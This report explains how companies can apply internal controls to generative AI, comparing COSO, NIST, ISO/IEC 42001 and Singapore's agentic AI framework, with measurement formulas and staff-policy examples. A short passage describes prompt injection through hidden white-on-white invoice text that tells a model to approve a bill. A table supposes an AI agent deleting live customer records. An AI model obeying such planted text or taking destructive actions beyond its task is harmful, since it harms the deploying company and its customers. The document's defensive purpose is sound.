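# Internal controls for companies that use generative AI: what has been proposed and whether it reduces incidents

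## Internal control, generative AI and what counts as an incident

Internal control is a process that a company's board, managers and staff run to give reasonable assurance that the company meets its objectives for operations, reporting and legal compliance. Examples include a rule that two people must sign large checks and a monthly comparison of the company's books with its bank statement.

Companies now use generative AI in finance, marketing, hiring and operations. Generative AI is software that produces text, images or code on request, usually using a large language model. Accountants, regulators, standards bodies and researchers have proposed many controls for it, mostly for deployers, the companies that use an AI system in their business rather than those that built it. It is harder to determine whether these controls reduce errors, misuse and legal trouble than whether a company has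 them, and doing so requires carefully defining what to count.

### Kinds of control and who runs them

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, gives one standard description of internal control in *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025). The document adapts for public bodies a framework by the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), which is sponsored by five associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives. GAO defines internal control as providing "reasonable" assurance because even a well-designed system cannot give absolute assurance when people make mistakes, managers override controls, colleagues collude and outside events intervene. So neither a single incident nor a year without one proves whether a company's controls were good.

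Controls differ first in timing. A preventive control stops an unwanted event before it happens, for example by blocking a customer-service chatbot from issuing refunds above $100. A detective control finds the event afterward, for example through a supervisor's review of the week's refunds every Friday. Corrective action then repairs the damage (the company reclaims the money) or the weakness that allowed it (someone rewrites the chatbot's instructions). GAO advises managers to consider prevention first because it is generally cheaper, and notes that the effectiveness of a detective control depends on how quickly correction follows. Where prevention is not feasible, managers should make detection stronger and faster. That fallback probably matters more for generative AI than for older software, since nobody can list in advance every bad sentence a chatbot might write.

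Human review and guardrails are two often discussed controls for generative AI. In human review, a person checks AI output before anyone uses it or acts on it. A guardrail automatically blocks, changes or flags what goes into or comes out of an AI system. GAO considers automated controls generally more reliable than manual ones because they are less prone to human error. This is plausible for a fixed rule such as a spending cap, but less obvious for a guardrail that runs on a language model, which can misjudge a case as a person can.

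Separation of duties, a safeguard older than generative AI, divides authorizing a transaction, recording it, reviewing it and handling the money among different people, so that no one person can make an error or commit a fraud and also hide it. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) applies the same rule to AI tools, recommending that whoever can change a tool's settings should not also approve its output. AI agents, which carry out several steps themselves, such as changing files or sending payments, can weaken this separation. An agent that matches an invoice, records it and pays it performs duties that a company may have deliberately divided among three people.

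Most large organizations also divide responsibility for control, commonly along the "three lines" described by the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), which revised its model in July 2026. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) describes the first line as business managers, who own the risks and operate the controls. Risk and compliance specialists form the second line, and they advise, monitor and challenge those managers. Internal audit, the third line, tests whether the rest works and reports to the board, without making management decisions. For a marketing chatbot, the head of marketing answers for what it tells customers, the compliance department sets limits and checks that marketing keeps to them, and an internal auditor later examines both. The IIA's *Statements of Position* allow the chief auditor to take on second-line work only with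 safeguards for independence. A company with few people who understand AI could easily have trouble keeping its audits independent, because the person best able to audit the AI policy may be the one who wrote it.

### How generative AI strains these controls

Conventional testing relies on software producing the same output whenever it gets the same input. An auditor who tests one overtime case in a payroll program can therefore infer how it treats all similar cases. A language model instead selects each next word from a range of probable ones, so the same request can produce different answers. Users can reduce this variation by lowering a setting called temperature, and at zero the model should always select the most probable word.

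Setting a model's temperature to zero does not guarantee that it will repeat its answers. In *LLM Output Drift*, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) ran five models on three finance tasks, with 16 runs per condition. At temperature zero, two small models returned identical text every time. The largest, with 120 billion parameters, did so in 12.5% of runs, although with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from 3.5% to 36%. Consistency also depended on the task. Database queries stayed stable even at a slightly higher temperature, while answers drawn from companies' annual filings varied. The study did not include the leading commercial models from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, and five models are weak evidence for a general rule about size. The test also measured whether the wording was identical, not whether the answers were correct, so a model could pass by repeating a mistake or fail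 with every figure right.

Much of the variation arises in the provider's systems. A provider processes many customers' requests in batches, and the batch size can slightly alter the arithmetic. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring cultural values in language models, cites a warning in Anthropic's documentation that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at a temperature of zero. It also describes a test by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 identical requests to a large model produced 80 different answers. After the lab changed the software that runs the model, all 1,000 answers matched. The problem can therefore be fixed, but usually not by a deployer that rents a model over the internet.

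For most business purposes, it matters more that a model's answers are correct every time than that they are worded the same every time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When the researchers required a correct answer on every repeat and every close variant of a question, the average for those five fell to 85.8%. The researchers chose questions on which a failure would be surprising, so neither figure estimates an error rate for office work. But the gap between the figures means that a tool that passes a test once may later fail on the same kind of case.

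The errors are also hard to see. A hallucination is false content that a model presents as fact, such as an invented court case, and it is worded as confidently as the rest of the output. Reviewers can't rely on clumsy wording or a missing reference to spot it, so COSO advises companies to treat output as a claim that needs checking.

A deployer may also test a tool carefully and find a month later that the vendor has replaced the model behind it. Ordinary change control, in which someone approves and records each change to a system, covers the company's own changes but can miss the vendor's entirely. Some vendor changes are accidental. Khatchadourian and Franco cite Anthropic's September 2025 report that a software fault had caused random anomalies in Claude's output, but only at certain batch sizes, so a customer's own test could well have missed it.

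Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and the documents it processes as one stream of text. An attacker can hide a command in a document, such as white-on-white text in an invoice instructing the model to mark the bill as approved, and the model may follow it. Passwords and access rights give little protection because an authorized employee opened the file. COSO warns that such inputs can extract confidential data or hijack a process.

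Finally, employees can use AI tools without the company's approval or knowledge. Such tools are called shadow AI. Someone who pastes a customer list into a free chatbot needs no purchase order and installs nothing, so the purchasing and IT departments, which would normally vet new software, do not find out. Any controls built into the company's approved tools do not apply to the chatbot.

### Incidents, near misses and legal exposure

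An incident is an event in which the use of AI caused harm, loss, a data exposure or a breach of law. A near miss is an event that would have become an incident if someone or something had not caught it first. Legal exposure is the possibility of having to answer to a court or regulator, and what that would cost. The invented cases below show how the same failure can appear as an incident, a near miss or legal exposure.

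| Department | Incident | The same failure as a near miss | Who might bring a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | An AI tool misreads an invoice, and the company pays $48,000 instead of $4,800 | A clerk compares the payment with the purchase order and stops it | Investors or a securities regulator, if the error reaches the published accounts |
| Marketing | A chatbot promises a customer a refund that company policy rules out | A guardrail blocks the message | The customer or a consumer protection agency |
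| Hiring | A screening tool ranks qualified women lower, and the company rejects them | A recruiter spots the pattern before any rejection goes out | The applicants or an anti-discrimination agency |
| Operations | An AI agent deletes live customer records while clearing out test files | The system requires a second approval, and an engineer refuses it | Customers or a data protection authority |

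These need separate measures because a control can reduce one while increasing another. A better reviewer turns incidents into near misses, so incidents fall and near misses rise. A company that adds the two together will see no improvement. A company with no controls will record hardly any near misses, because nobody is there to catch mistakes. Better monitoring can also raise the number of reported incidents while the true number stays flat. Legal exposure can differ from actual harm. An agent that deletes a team's internal notes causes a real loss but probably no lawsuit. A hiring tool may attract a claim that is expensive to defeat even if it has harmed nobody.

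*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compared the main official definitions of an AI incident and found that they disagree on whether to count near misses. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, includes "near harm", while the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) requires actual harm. The EU's AI Act has a still narrower category, the "serious incident", which covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. A company's refund chatbot could therefore make many errors in a year without causing a serious incident under the Act.

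If a chatbot gives the same wrong answer to 400 customers, that could count as one incident or 400, and Sidhu and colleagues list the question as unsolved. A company can use either method if it does so consistently, but two companies that count differently cannot compare their totals. The same paper notes that other high-risk industries systematically record near misses and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. It also cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those incidents may not resemble a deployer's problems, but they suggest that a count based only on automatic alerts would be too low.

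### How many errors a control leaves

A short formula helps in judging claims about any control. Let *e* be the share of AI outputs that contain a harmful error. Coverage, *c*, is the share of AI uses that actually pass through the control. The catch rate, *d*, is the share of errors passing through the control that it stops. The control removes *c·d* of all errors, so the share of outputs that still contain one is

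*e*(1 − *c·d*).

In a hypothetical example, a company produces 10,000 outputs, of which 2%, or 200, contain errors. With 80% coverage, 160 of these errors reach the control. With a 60% catch rate, the control stops 96 of them. The other 104 errors remain, 40 because they never reached the control and 64 because it didn't catch them.

Because coverage and catch rate multiply, a high value of one cannot make up for a low value of the other. In this example, a perfect reviewer would still miss the 40 errors they were never shown. A guardrail that stops 90% of the errors in the AI use it covers, but covers only 30% of the company's AI use, would leave 146 of the 200 errors. Vendors and researchers tend to measure catch rates, which are easier to test in a laboratory, but a catch rate without a coverage figure is of little use for estimating how many errors a control would stop in a company.

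The formula overstates how many errors the control stops if uncovered outputs are worse than covered ones, and there are good reasons to think they are. Shadow AI falls outside the controls and probably includes some of the most careless use, and people skip reviews when they are in a hurry, which is also when they make mistakes. Suppose the same 200 errors are distributed differently, with 1% of the 8,000 covered outputs wrong and 6% of the 2,000 uncovered ones. Only 80 errors now go through the control, which stops 48, so 152 remain instead of 104. The formula can also understate the benefit. If the company deliberately sends its riskiest work to review, so that 2.4% of covered outputs are wrong and 0.4% of the rest, about 85 errors remain.

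For *d*, an error counts as stopped only if it is corrected before it causes harm, so flagging a wrong payment after the money has gone does not count. The effects of two controls cannot simply be added together. A second control with the same coverage and catch rate would cut the 104 remaining errors to about 54 if its successes were unrelated to those of the first. If it missed the same errors, which seems likely when both controls are language models trained on similar text, all 104 would remain. The formula also leaves out false alarms, and unless "harmful" is carefully defined, it counts a misspelled name the same as a misdirected million-dollar payment.

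### What would show that a control works

A written policy is evidence that a control exists, and logs showing that staff sent 80% of outputs to review are evidence that people follow it. The logs also give a value for *c*. To show that the control reduces incidents, one also needs a comparison group of similar people or companies without it.

A randomized trial provides the best evidence on whether a control reduces incidents, because it assigns people to work with or without the control at random, so the groups should otherwise be alike. Measurement before and after a company introduces a control is weaker, because the vendor may have updated the model in the same month or the staff may have gained experience. Comparisons between firms are weaker still, because companies that adopt controls tend to differ from those that do not, for example in size and caution. Surveys record what managers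 believe about their controls. A single case can show that a particular failure is possible, and often how it happened, but not how common it is. This ranking is only a starting point, since a trial with students on an artificial task may be less useful to a bank than two years of its own well-kept error logs.

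## The control frameworks that have been proposed

The fullest attempt to apply internal control to generative AI is COSO's guidance, released on February 23, 2026. COSO, a private body formed in 1985, cannot compel anyone to follow its advice. But companies use its 2013 *Internal Control – Integrated Framework* more than any other framework to evaluate their controls over financial reporting, according to Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI*. Many accountants and auditors will therefore apply COSO's concepts to AI.

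Three academics, a managing director at the audit firm EY and a finance director at Meta wrote the guidance, which applies the 2013 framework to generative AI without changing it. KPMG's *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026) cautions that the guidance is neither a set of required controls nor a complete list of risks. COSO is less clear, since it promises "minimum control expectations" but says the examples in the appendix that contains them are illustrative. KPMG's reading seems safer, because a company could adopt every control in the appendix and still lack one it needs.

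### COSO's principles, capability types and checks

The 2013 framework has five components, which COSO divides into 17 principles:

- Control environment (principles 1 to 5): ethical values, board oversight, clear responsibilities, competent staff and accountability.
- Risk assessment (6 to 9): setting objectives, then looking for risks to them, including fraud and significant changes.
- Control activities (10 to 12): the checks themselves, general controls over technology, and the policies and procedures that put them into practice.
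- Information and communication (13 to 15): good records, and telling the right people inside and outside the company.
- Monitoring (16 and 17): testing whether the controls still work, and reporting weaknesses to someone who can fix them.

COSO adds an explanation of what each principle requires for generative AI. Clear responsibility, for example, means that every AI tool has a named owner and that someone is also responsible for its prompts and the data it searches. Control over technology means that staff treat a prompt like any other system setting, with a version history, an approval step and a way to restore the old version. Under the principle on objectives, COSO advises companies to ask whether they need generative AI at all, because conventional software is more reliable for some tasks. Using conventional software for a task also avoids hallucinations in it.

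Products change quickly, so COSO sorts AI uses into eight "capability types" based on what the system does. Its appendix lists risks, controls and metrics for each type. The table shows one control and one metric from the appendix for each type.

| Capability type | Example | One control | One metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting data | Pulling discount terms from contracts | A person checks fields with low confidence scores | Accuracy for each document template |
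| Transforming and combining data | Converting several carriers' shipping data to one format | Staff reconcile the data before and after conversion | Share of conversion rules with automated tests |
| Processing transactions | Matching invoices to purchase orders | The system posts a match automatically only above a tested confidence level | How often staff reverse or override a posting |
| Running workflows with AI agents | Reconciling accounts and assigning follow-up tasks | Staff simulate changes to the workflow before using them | Number of conflicts with separation of duties |
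| Forecasting and judgment | Modeling cash flow | Staff compare past forecasts with actual results | Average percentage error |
| Monitoring | Finding duplicate vendor records | Two people approve changes to the detection rules | Share of alerts that are correct, and share of real cases found |
| Retrieving and summarizing | Condensing a new privacy regulation | Every claim needs a citation | Share of summaries that reviewers correct |
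| Assisting people through chat | Drafting a shareholder letter | Someone verifies the text before it enters official records | Number of data leaks |

The profiles contain about 25 metrics. Most measure how accurate a system is or whether people follow the control, such as the share of decisions with a reviewer's sign-off. Only the number of data leaks is clearly a count of incidents. COSO sets no targets for the metrics, which is understandable for guidance that covers every industry, so two companies could both follow it closely and accept very different error rates.

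COSO's implementation roadmap has six steps. The company sets up a governance committee, makes an inventory of its AI uses, assesses the risks of each use, designs controls, puts them into operation with training, and monitors the results before starting again. The sample inventory entry, for a tool that reads invoices, lists the tool's owner (accounts payable), the data source (vendors' PDFs), the model (GPT-4o, from an outside supplier), and how critical the use is (moderately).

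The inventory largely determines which uses of AI the controls cover, because a use missing from it gets no owner, no risk assessment and no control designed for it. COSO recommends periodic scans and surveys to find shadow AI, but it offers no way to estimate how much they miss.

COSO also lists five ways to check an AI system: human review, performance testing, comparison across models, data monitoring and third-party validation. It leaves each company to decide which methods to combine and does not estimate how many errors each would catch.

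Human review can range from redoing all the AI's work to sampling only the exceptions. A reviewer who sees only the cases that the system marked as doubtful cannot catch errors it made with high confidence. In performance testing, a company runs the tool on test cases, including difficult ones, and measures how accurate and complete the answers are. The results may not hold for kinds of documents missing from the test cases.

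In cross-model comparison, a company gives the same task to independent models, or to a conventional rule-based program, and investigates where the answers differ. The conventional program is probably the better benchmark where one exists, since two language models can make the same mistake. Data monitoring looks for unusual patterns in the output over time. It can reveal that a tool is getting worse, but it may miss a mistake the tool has made from the start, because the output shows no change. In third-party validation, an outsider reviews or certifies the system. This is most useful when a vendor will not show customers how its model works, but the findings apply only to the version examined.

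### A contract assistant under the five components

COSO twice uses the example of a tool that extracts clauses from contracts. In the longer version, "The Disappearing Clause", a global legal team uses generative AI to find "termination for convenience" clauses in supplier contracts, which let a party end a contract without showing that the other side did anything wrong. COSO links the case to three of its five components, and its appendix profile for data extraction has material on the other two.

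For the control environment, the legal department sponsors the tool and limits it to approved classes of documents. Authorized users complete a training checklist before release. Before the team uses the tool to find a new type of clause, the team runs a side-by-side pilot and the tool's owner reviews the results. This puts responsibility on people who can tell whether the tool has read a contract correctly.

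The risk assessment covers what could go wrong. The tool could miss a clause or extract the wrong text, especially from a poor scan. A contract could contain personal information that the tool should not process, or someone could have tampered with the file. A vendor update or an unfamiliar contract template could also reduce accuracy. COSO advises companies to consider incomplete and incorrect extraction separately, and incomplete extraction is probably more dangerous for this tool. A lawyer who reads a wrongly extracted clause may notice that it concerns something else, but has no text to check if the tool misses the clause. In a similar example in the appendix, a tool misread a vendor's unusual wording as "no discount", which looks like an ordinary answer.

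The team designed its control activities after finding in testing that the tool's accuracy was high on clean PDFs but dropped sharply on scanned faxes. It added a program that identifies the type of document and set a confidence threshold, so that a person handles any fax on which the tool's confidence is low. Reviewers also have to confirm extractions before anyone bases a legal decision on them. The threshold works only if the tool's confidence tends to be low when it is wrong. Confirming the extracted clauses does not catch a clause the tool left out unless the reviewer goes back to the full contract, and doing that every time would use up much of the time the tool saves.

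Under information and communication, the team labels each output with the source file, the version and the method of capture, and stores a confidence score for each field. If a fault is found later, the team can use these records to find the contracts it affected. The team also tells users of the results what they still need to verify.

Monitoring includes an accuracy dashboard for each type of document and periodic checks against the original contracts. Suppose that 1,000 contracts contain the clause, 900 of them clean PDFs and 100 faxes, and that the tool misses 1% of the clauses in the PDFs and 20% of those in the faxes. It then misses 29 clauses. Someone who saw only the overall accuracy of 97% would not know that the tool fails on one fax in five.

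In the case COSO describes, quarterly monitoring showed that a vendor's update to its text-recognition software had made the tool worse, and the team restored the earlier version within 24 hours. But if the vendor made the update just after a quarterly check, almost three months of contracts could have gone through the weaker version before the problem was detected. The appendix also calls for a review whenever a vendor changes its model, which would shorten the delay if the vendor announces its changes.

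COSO does not name the company or give error rates from before and after the new controls. The case shows how the components fit together, but a legal department cannot use it to predict the number of missed clauses.

### Risk frameworks and a certifiable standard

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, takes a wider view of harm than COSO. COSO discusses bias mainly as a risk to the company, which could face legal, regulatory and reputational trouble or lose money through poor decisions. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023) also covers harm to individuals, communities and society. By that standard, a screening tool that unfairly rejects applicants has failed even if it never harms the employer.

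NIST's voluntary framework has four functions. "Govern" means setting policies and responsibilities for the whole organization. "Map" means working out what a system is for, where people will use it and whom it could affect. "Measure" means testing and tracking the risks, and "manage" means deciding which ones to act on and how. In the contract example, mapping would identify the suppliers who could lose business because of a misread clause, a group that COSO's case does not mention.

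NIST's 2024 supplement, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*, describes 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. Several are familiar to any company that uses generative AI, including hallucination (which NIST calls "confabulation"), privacy leaks, harmful bias and excessive reliance on AI. Others, such as help with making chemical or biological weapons, matter more to the companies that build models. The suggested actions focus on governance, testing before deployment, tracing the origin of content, and incident disclosure. Disclosure matters for judging whether controls work, because researchers cannot compare incident rates without it.

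NIST is now revising the 2023 framework. The White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed it to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. NIST is also preparing supplements. It released a concept note in April 2026 for a profile on critical infrastructure, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. KPMG's *NIST Draft Cybersecurity Framework for AI* (2026) describes a preliminary draft of another profile, which extends NIST's cybersecurity framework to AI. A deployer that builds its controls around the 2023 text will probably have to update them.

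ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines that govern an organization's use of AI. Top management must adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. The organization must assess its AI risks and the possible effects on people, choose controls, audit itself, review the results and correct weaknesses. An annex lists reference controls, and the organization must justify leaving any out.

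Unlike COSO's guidance, the standard lets a company hire an outside body to certify that it meets the requirements. *Approaches to Responsible Governance of GenAI in Organizations* (Joshi, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) describes it as particularly suitable for companies that operate internationally or want certification. The certificate covers the management system, so it does not establish the error rate of any particular tool. A certified company could still choose a poor confidence threshold for its contract assistant.

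### Academic frameworks

Schneider, Abraham and Meske (2024), in *Governance of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Companies*, based their framework on a review of the research literature. A further round of review in 2026 added references but did not change the framework. The framework covers data, models, systems, people and the organization, and it links the conditions a company faces to its governance methods and to the results it hopes for. The paper classifies ISO/IEC 42001 as a generic standard that predates generative AI.

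Schneider and colleagues' main theoretical claim is that use partly determines what a company has to govern. With older AI, a company could usually specify a system and its purpose in advance. With generative AI, one employee can make a general chatbot into a translation service with a single instruction, and the next can use it for something riskier. In their example, a marketing employee's use of ChatGPT to improve a product text may be acceptable, but using it for a patent application could leak an invention. This is a good argument against approving tools once and for all, and it also shows a problem with COSO's inventory. The company would learn little from an entry for "ChatGPT", and a list of everything employees do with it would be out of date within days.

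Schneider and colleagues also pay more attention to the drawbacks of controls. They point out that human oversight may reduce legal risk but makes tasks take longer, which reduces the benefit of using AI. COSO advises keeping documentation and review in proportion to the risk, but it gives no method for deciding when a control costs more than the errors it prevents.

Joshi and colleagues, most of them at the Vector Institute in Toronto, combined a literature review with weekly discussions among industry experts. They found four gaps in existing frameworks: risk categories that are too general, poor fit with particular industries, weak tools for managing vendors, and unclear accountability. Their plan divides responsibility among executives, middle managers and the staff who build and run the systems, and has staff report policies that do not work in practice. They recommend that small companies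 begin with data protection, ethical practices and basic compliance, and add the rest as their use of AI grows. COSO's later guidance, published in 2026, addresses some of these gaps with named owners and controls for each capability type. Vendors remain hard to manage because companies still cannot see most of the changes their suppliers make.

### Guidance for AI agents

COSO treats AI agents as one of its eight capability types. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote a separate framework for them, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), first published in January. It has four parts: limiting risks in advance, making people accountable, using technical controls, and enabling users to act responsibly.

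IMDA distinguishes what an agent can do from how freely it decides when to do it. An agent that can only read a database can do little even if nobody supervises it, and a company can limit the autonomy of an agent that makes payments by requiring approval for each one. Companies can therefore adjust the two separately instead of only accepting or rejecting an agent. IMDA also considers whether an action can be reversed, and it recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions.

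The authority acknowledges that having humans continuously oversee every agent becomes impractical at scale. Because people tend to trust a system that is usually right, the authority also advises companies to audit their human reviewers regularly. It warns that errors can spread when agents work together. If one agent invents an inventory figure, others may order too much or too little stock before anyone sees the mistake. COSO's list of checks covers many of the same points but has less on how errors spread between agents.

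IMDA updated the framework on May 20, 2026. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the new version adds practices and case studies on systems with several agents, agents from outside suppliers, and excessive trust in automation. The table compares the main controls in the six frameworks.

| Framework | Who is responsible | Before use | Human review | After launch |
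|---|---|---|---|---|
| COSO | A named owner for each tool | Inventory, risk assessment and pilot tests | In proportion to the risk | Accuracy metrics, with triggers for restoring an earlier version |
| NIST | Roles and policies across the organization | Mapping of context and effects; testing | Treats excessive reliance on AI as a risk | Risk tracking and incident disclosure |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Top management, which assigns roles | Risk and impact assessments | The company decides from its risk assessment | Internal audits and management reviews |
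| IMDA | Duties divided among staff and vendors | Limits on tools and access; agent tests | Approval of high-stakes or irreversible actions | Gradual rollout and continuous monitoring |
| Schneider and colleagues | Specialist roles and committees | Experiments in a controlled setting | Spread over drafting, refining and reviewing | Reassessment as technology, law and uses change |
| Joshi and colleagues | Executives, middle managers and operating staff | Risk mapping and controlled tests | Staff who can step in when a system goes wrong | Monitoring until the company retires the system |

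All six frameworks have the same core steps of assigning owners, assessing risks, testing before use and monitoring afterward. A company's choice of framework probably matters less than how well it carries out those steps.

### What the frameworks rest on

The people who write these frameworks draw on one another's work. Schneider and colleagues started from NIST's framework, and Joshi and colleagues based theirs partly on NIST's and on Singapore's earlier work. Agreement among frameworks is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and six that recommend human review should not be counted as six independent findings that it works.

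COSO cites no outcome data for its controls. It does not compare companies that use them with companies that don't, and it gives no catch rate for any of its five checking methods, which it describes as emerging industry practice. Its one claim about speed is that its templates cut the time needed to set up controls "from months to weeks", and it gives no figures to support this.

The guidance builds on an earlier framework by four of its five authors. Accounting Today's *Framework provides starting point for gen AI governance* reports that more than 1,000 accounting professionals and academics helped to identify risks and to propose and evaluate controls. This makes it less likely that the framework misses an obvious risk, but people can judge whether a control sounds sensible without knowing how many errors it stops. The framework's biggest users at the time were Connor Group, which helped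 to draft it, and Boomi, which sponsored it, so early adoption was not much of an independent test. Participating companies were also offered data for comparing the maturity of their governance with that of others, but the data would have been far more informative with incident counts alongside the maturity scores.

NIST developed its framework over 18 months and received about 400 sets of formal comments from more than 240 organizations. It is unusually open about not having evaluated the result, which *Effectiveness of the AI RMF* (2023) leaves to future work. The document lists nine benefits that users can expect, including better processes, clearer policies, a stronger risk culture and more capacity for testing, but a company could gain all nine without having fewer incidents. In its roadmap, NIST plans to work with specialists in program evaluation to find ways of measuring the framework's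 effects.

NIST limited the generative AI profile to risks for which empirical evidence already existed and left out more speculative ones. Evidence that hallucinations occur is a good reason to look for a control, but it cannot show that a suggested control prevents them. NIST also describes the science of AI measurement and safety as generally immature, which helps explain why it reports so little about the controls' effects.

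The other frameworks have similar foundations. IMDA collected current best practices from government agencies and leading companies. Rajah & Tann, a law firm that contributed to the May update, explains in its summary, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies*, that the case studies are meant to show other organizations how their counterparts applied the recommendations. The case studies are evidence that companies can implement the controls. Schneider and colleagues expect good governance to reduce leaks of intellectual property and legal risk, and they "conjecture" that employees will view it favorably. They cite studies that measured productivity gains of around 25% from using generative AI, but those studies did not test governance. They leave empirical research on their framework to others.

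In the Journal of Accountancy's *COSO creates audit-ready guidance for governing generative AI*, COSO's chair, Lucia Wind, calls the 2013 framework a "clear, proven structure". David Wood, who co-wrote the guidance, argues that established control principles let companies build systems that are adaptable and ready for audit. COSO says the framework has lasted because it describes what a company needs in place and does not depend on any particular technology.

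This supports a reasonable case against waiting for trials. Separation of duties makes fraud harder because a dishonest employee needs an accomplice, whether the employee uses a ledger or a chatbot. Companies are already using generative AI, so delaying controls also carries risk. A trial might take a year, by which time the vendor could have replaced the model. One of COSO's own cases supports the argument. A generative AI process failed to record an expense after a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly bills, and accountants found the omission in their normal month-end comparison of actual and expected figures. The comparison caught the error even though it wasn't designed for AI, but too late to avoid a longer month-end close and an adjustment the following month to which the error contributed.

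The argument is strongest for controls that do not depend on how the AI behaves. An agent without access to the payment system cannot use it to pay a false invoice, however persuasive the invoice is. Comparing payments with independent bank records can reveal a wrong payment whether a person or a model caused it. Companies have good reason to adopt such controls now, provided they check that the controls work as intended.

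The evidence is much weaker for controls that depend on a model's confidence score, a second model's judgment or a reviewer's attention. COSO notes that generative AI, unlike the rule-based software robots in its earlier guidance, does not follow fixed logic. Experience with those robots is therefore a poor guide to how often a lawyer will notice a missing clause in a fluent summary. The principle that someone should check important work may be sound, but a company cannot infer from it whether its reviewers catch 30% of the errors or 90%.

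A company can introduce these controls and test whether they work at the same time. The legal department in COSO's example could introduce its new review procedure in a randomly chosen half of its teams, and in the rest three months later. Lawyers who did not know which teams had the procedure could then read a sample of contracts from both groups in full and count the missed clauses. Delaying the control for some teams would be a poor choice where a single error could be disastrous, but it would be acceptable for ordinary supplier contracts.

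## Rules for staff on tools, data and training

An acceptable-use policy sets out what employees may do with AI tools. It is easy to write and can take effect the day a manager signs it. But employees can still break it, so companies back it with training and with software that blocks tools or inspects what staff enter into them.

### What an acceptable-use policy covers

The table gives an invented example of each usual part of such a policy and one way it can fail.

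| Part | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Approved tools | Staff may use the company's chatbot account and no other | A vendor adds an AI feature to software that staff already use |
| Prohibited data | Nobody may enter customer names, passwords or unpublished accounts | An employee does not realize that a spreadsheet has a hidden column of names |
| Uses needing permission | The legal department must approve any AI screening of job applicants | Approval takes three weeks and the vacancy closes in two |
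| Disclosure | Analysts tell their manager which parts of a report a model drafted | Analysts fear that the manager will value their work less |
| Training | Staff take a course before they receive an account | People pass the course and skip the checks under a deadline |
| Sanctions | A warning for a first breach, dismissal for a serious one | Staff hide mistakes that the company needs to know about |

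A company usually sorts its information into classes, such as public, internal and confidential, and states which tools employees may use with each class. A marketing employee could then paste a published press release into almost any chatbot and an internal sales plan only into the company's own account, but could not paste a customer list into any of them. The weak point is that employees must classify the material themselves, often in the few seconds before they paste it.

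A policy for employees may also fail to cover outsiders who work for the company. Wilbur (2026), in *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors*, cites the Canadian case Reddy v. Saroya, in which a contractor drafted a court document containing invented citations. The lawyer in charge had banned AI tools at the firm, but the Alberta Court of Appeal still held them responsible.

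The threat of sanctions can keep a company from learning about mistakes. After two of its lawyers cited nonexistent cases, the US law firm Morgan & Morgan reminded its more than 1,000 lawyers that using fictitious case law could get them fired, according to Wilbur. That warning gives lawyers a good reason to check citations before filing, but also a reason to keep quiet about errors they discover afterward. A company should therefore probably be more lenient with people who promptly report their own mistakes.

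### Blocking, company accounts and data-loss prevention

The simplest technical measure is to block AI websites on the company's network and laptops. An administrator keeps a list of blocked addresses, but new tools appear faster than anyone can add them, and employees can still use AI tools on their own phones. Blocking a site also prevents harmless uses of it.

Company accounts give staff an approved way to use generative AI. Employees sign in with their work identity, and the company negotiates terms with the provider, which typically agrees not to train models on the data and to delete it after a set period. The company can also keep logs and close the account when someone leaves. The data still goes to the provider, so a company account does not help if a client's contract forbids sharing data with outside suppliers.

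Employers can see almost nothing of how staff use AI tools through personal accounts. *GPT Adoption and the Impact of Disclosure Policies* (Yang, Restrepo Amariles and colleagues, 2025) describes a January 2024 ruling by the Hamburg labor court on a company that let staff use ChatGPT this way. The court found that the company was not monitoring its employees, because it did not know who was using the tool, when or how much. A company in that position would also not know whether anyone followed its data rules.

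Data-loss prevention software inspects material before it leaves the company. A program on the laptop or in the browser reads the text an employee pastes or the file they upload, and checks it against a set of rules. Some rules look for patterns, such as payment card numbers. The last digit of a card number is calculated from the others, so the software can repeat the calculation and rule out about nine in ten random numbers of the right length. Other rules compare the text with stored "fingerprints" of confidential documents. A classifier, often a language model, can look for material with no fixed pattern, such as merger plans. The software then records the event, warns the employee, removes the sensitive part or blocks the transfer.

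Each method has gaps. Fingerprints catch a copied paragraph but may miss the same facts in the employee's own words, and software that reads only text can miss information in a screenshot. The rules can also raise many false alarms because most of what people paste is harmless.

Suppose employees paste text into AI tools 100,000 times a month and 1,000 of those pastes contain sensitive data. The software covers 60% of the pastes, so it checks 600 sensitive ones and 59,400 harmless ones. If it detects 70% of the sensitive pastes, it raises 420 correct alerts. If it also wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones, it raises 1,188 false alerts. Almost three in four alerts are then false, and employees may learn to click past them.

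The choice between warning and blocking depends on how employees respond. If half the employees who receive a correct warning stop, the company prevents 210 of the 1,000 sensitive pastes. Blocking would prevent all 420 that the software detects, but if a quarter of the blocked employees retype the material on a phone, it prevents only 315, and the company has no record of the other 105. Blocking still prevents more than warning here, but it would prevent fewer if more than half the blocked employees switched to their phones.

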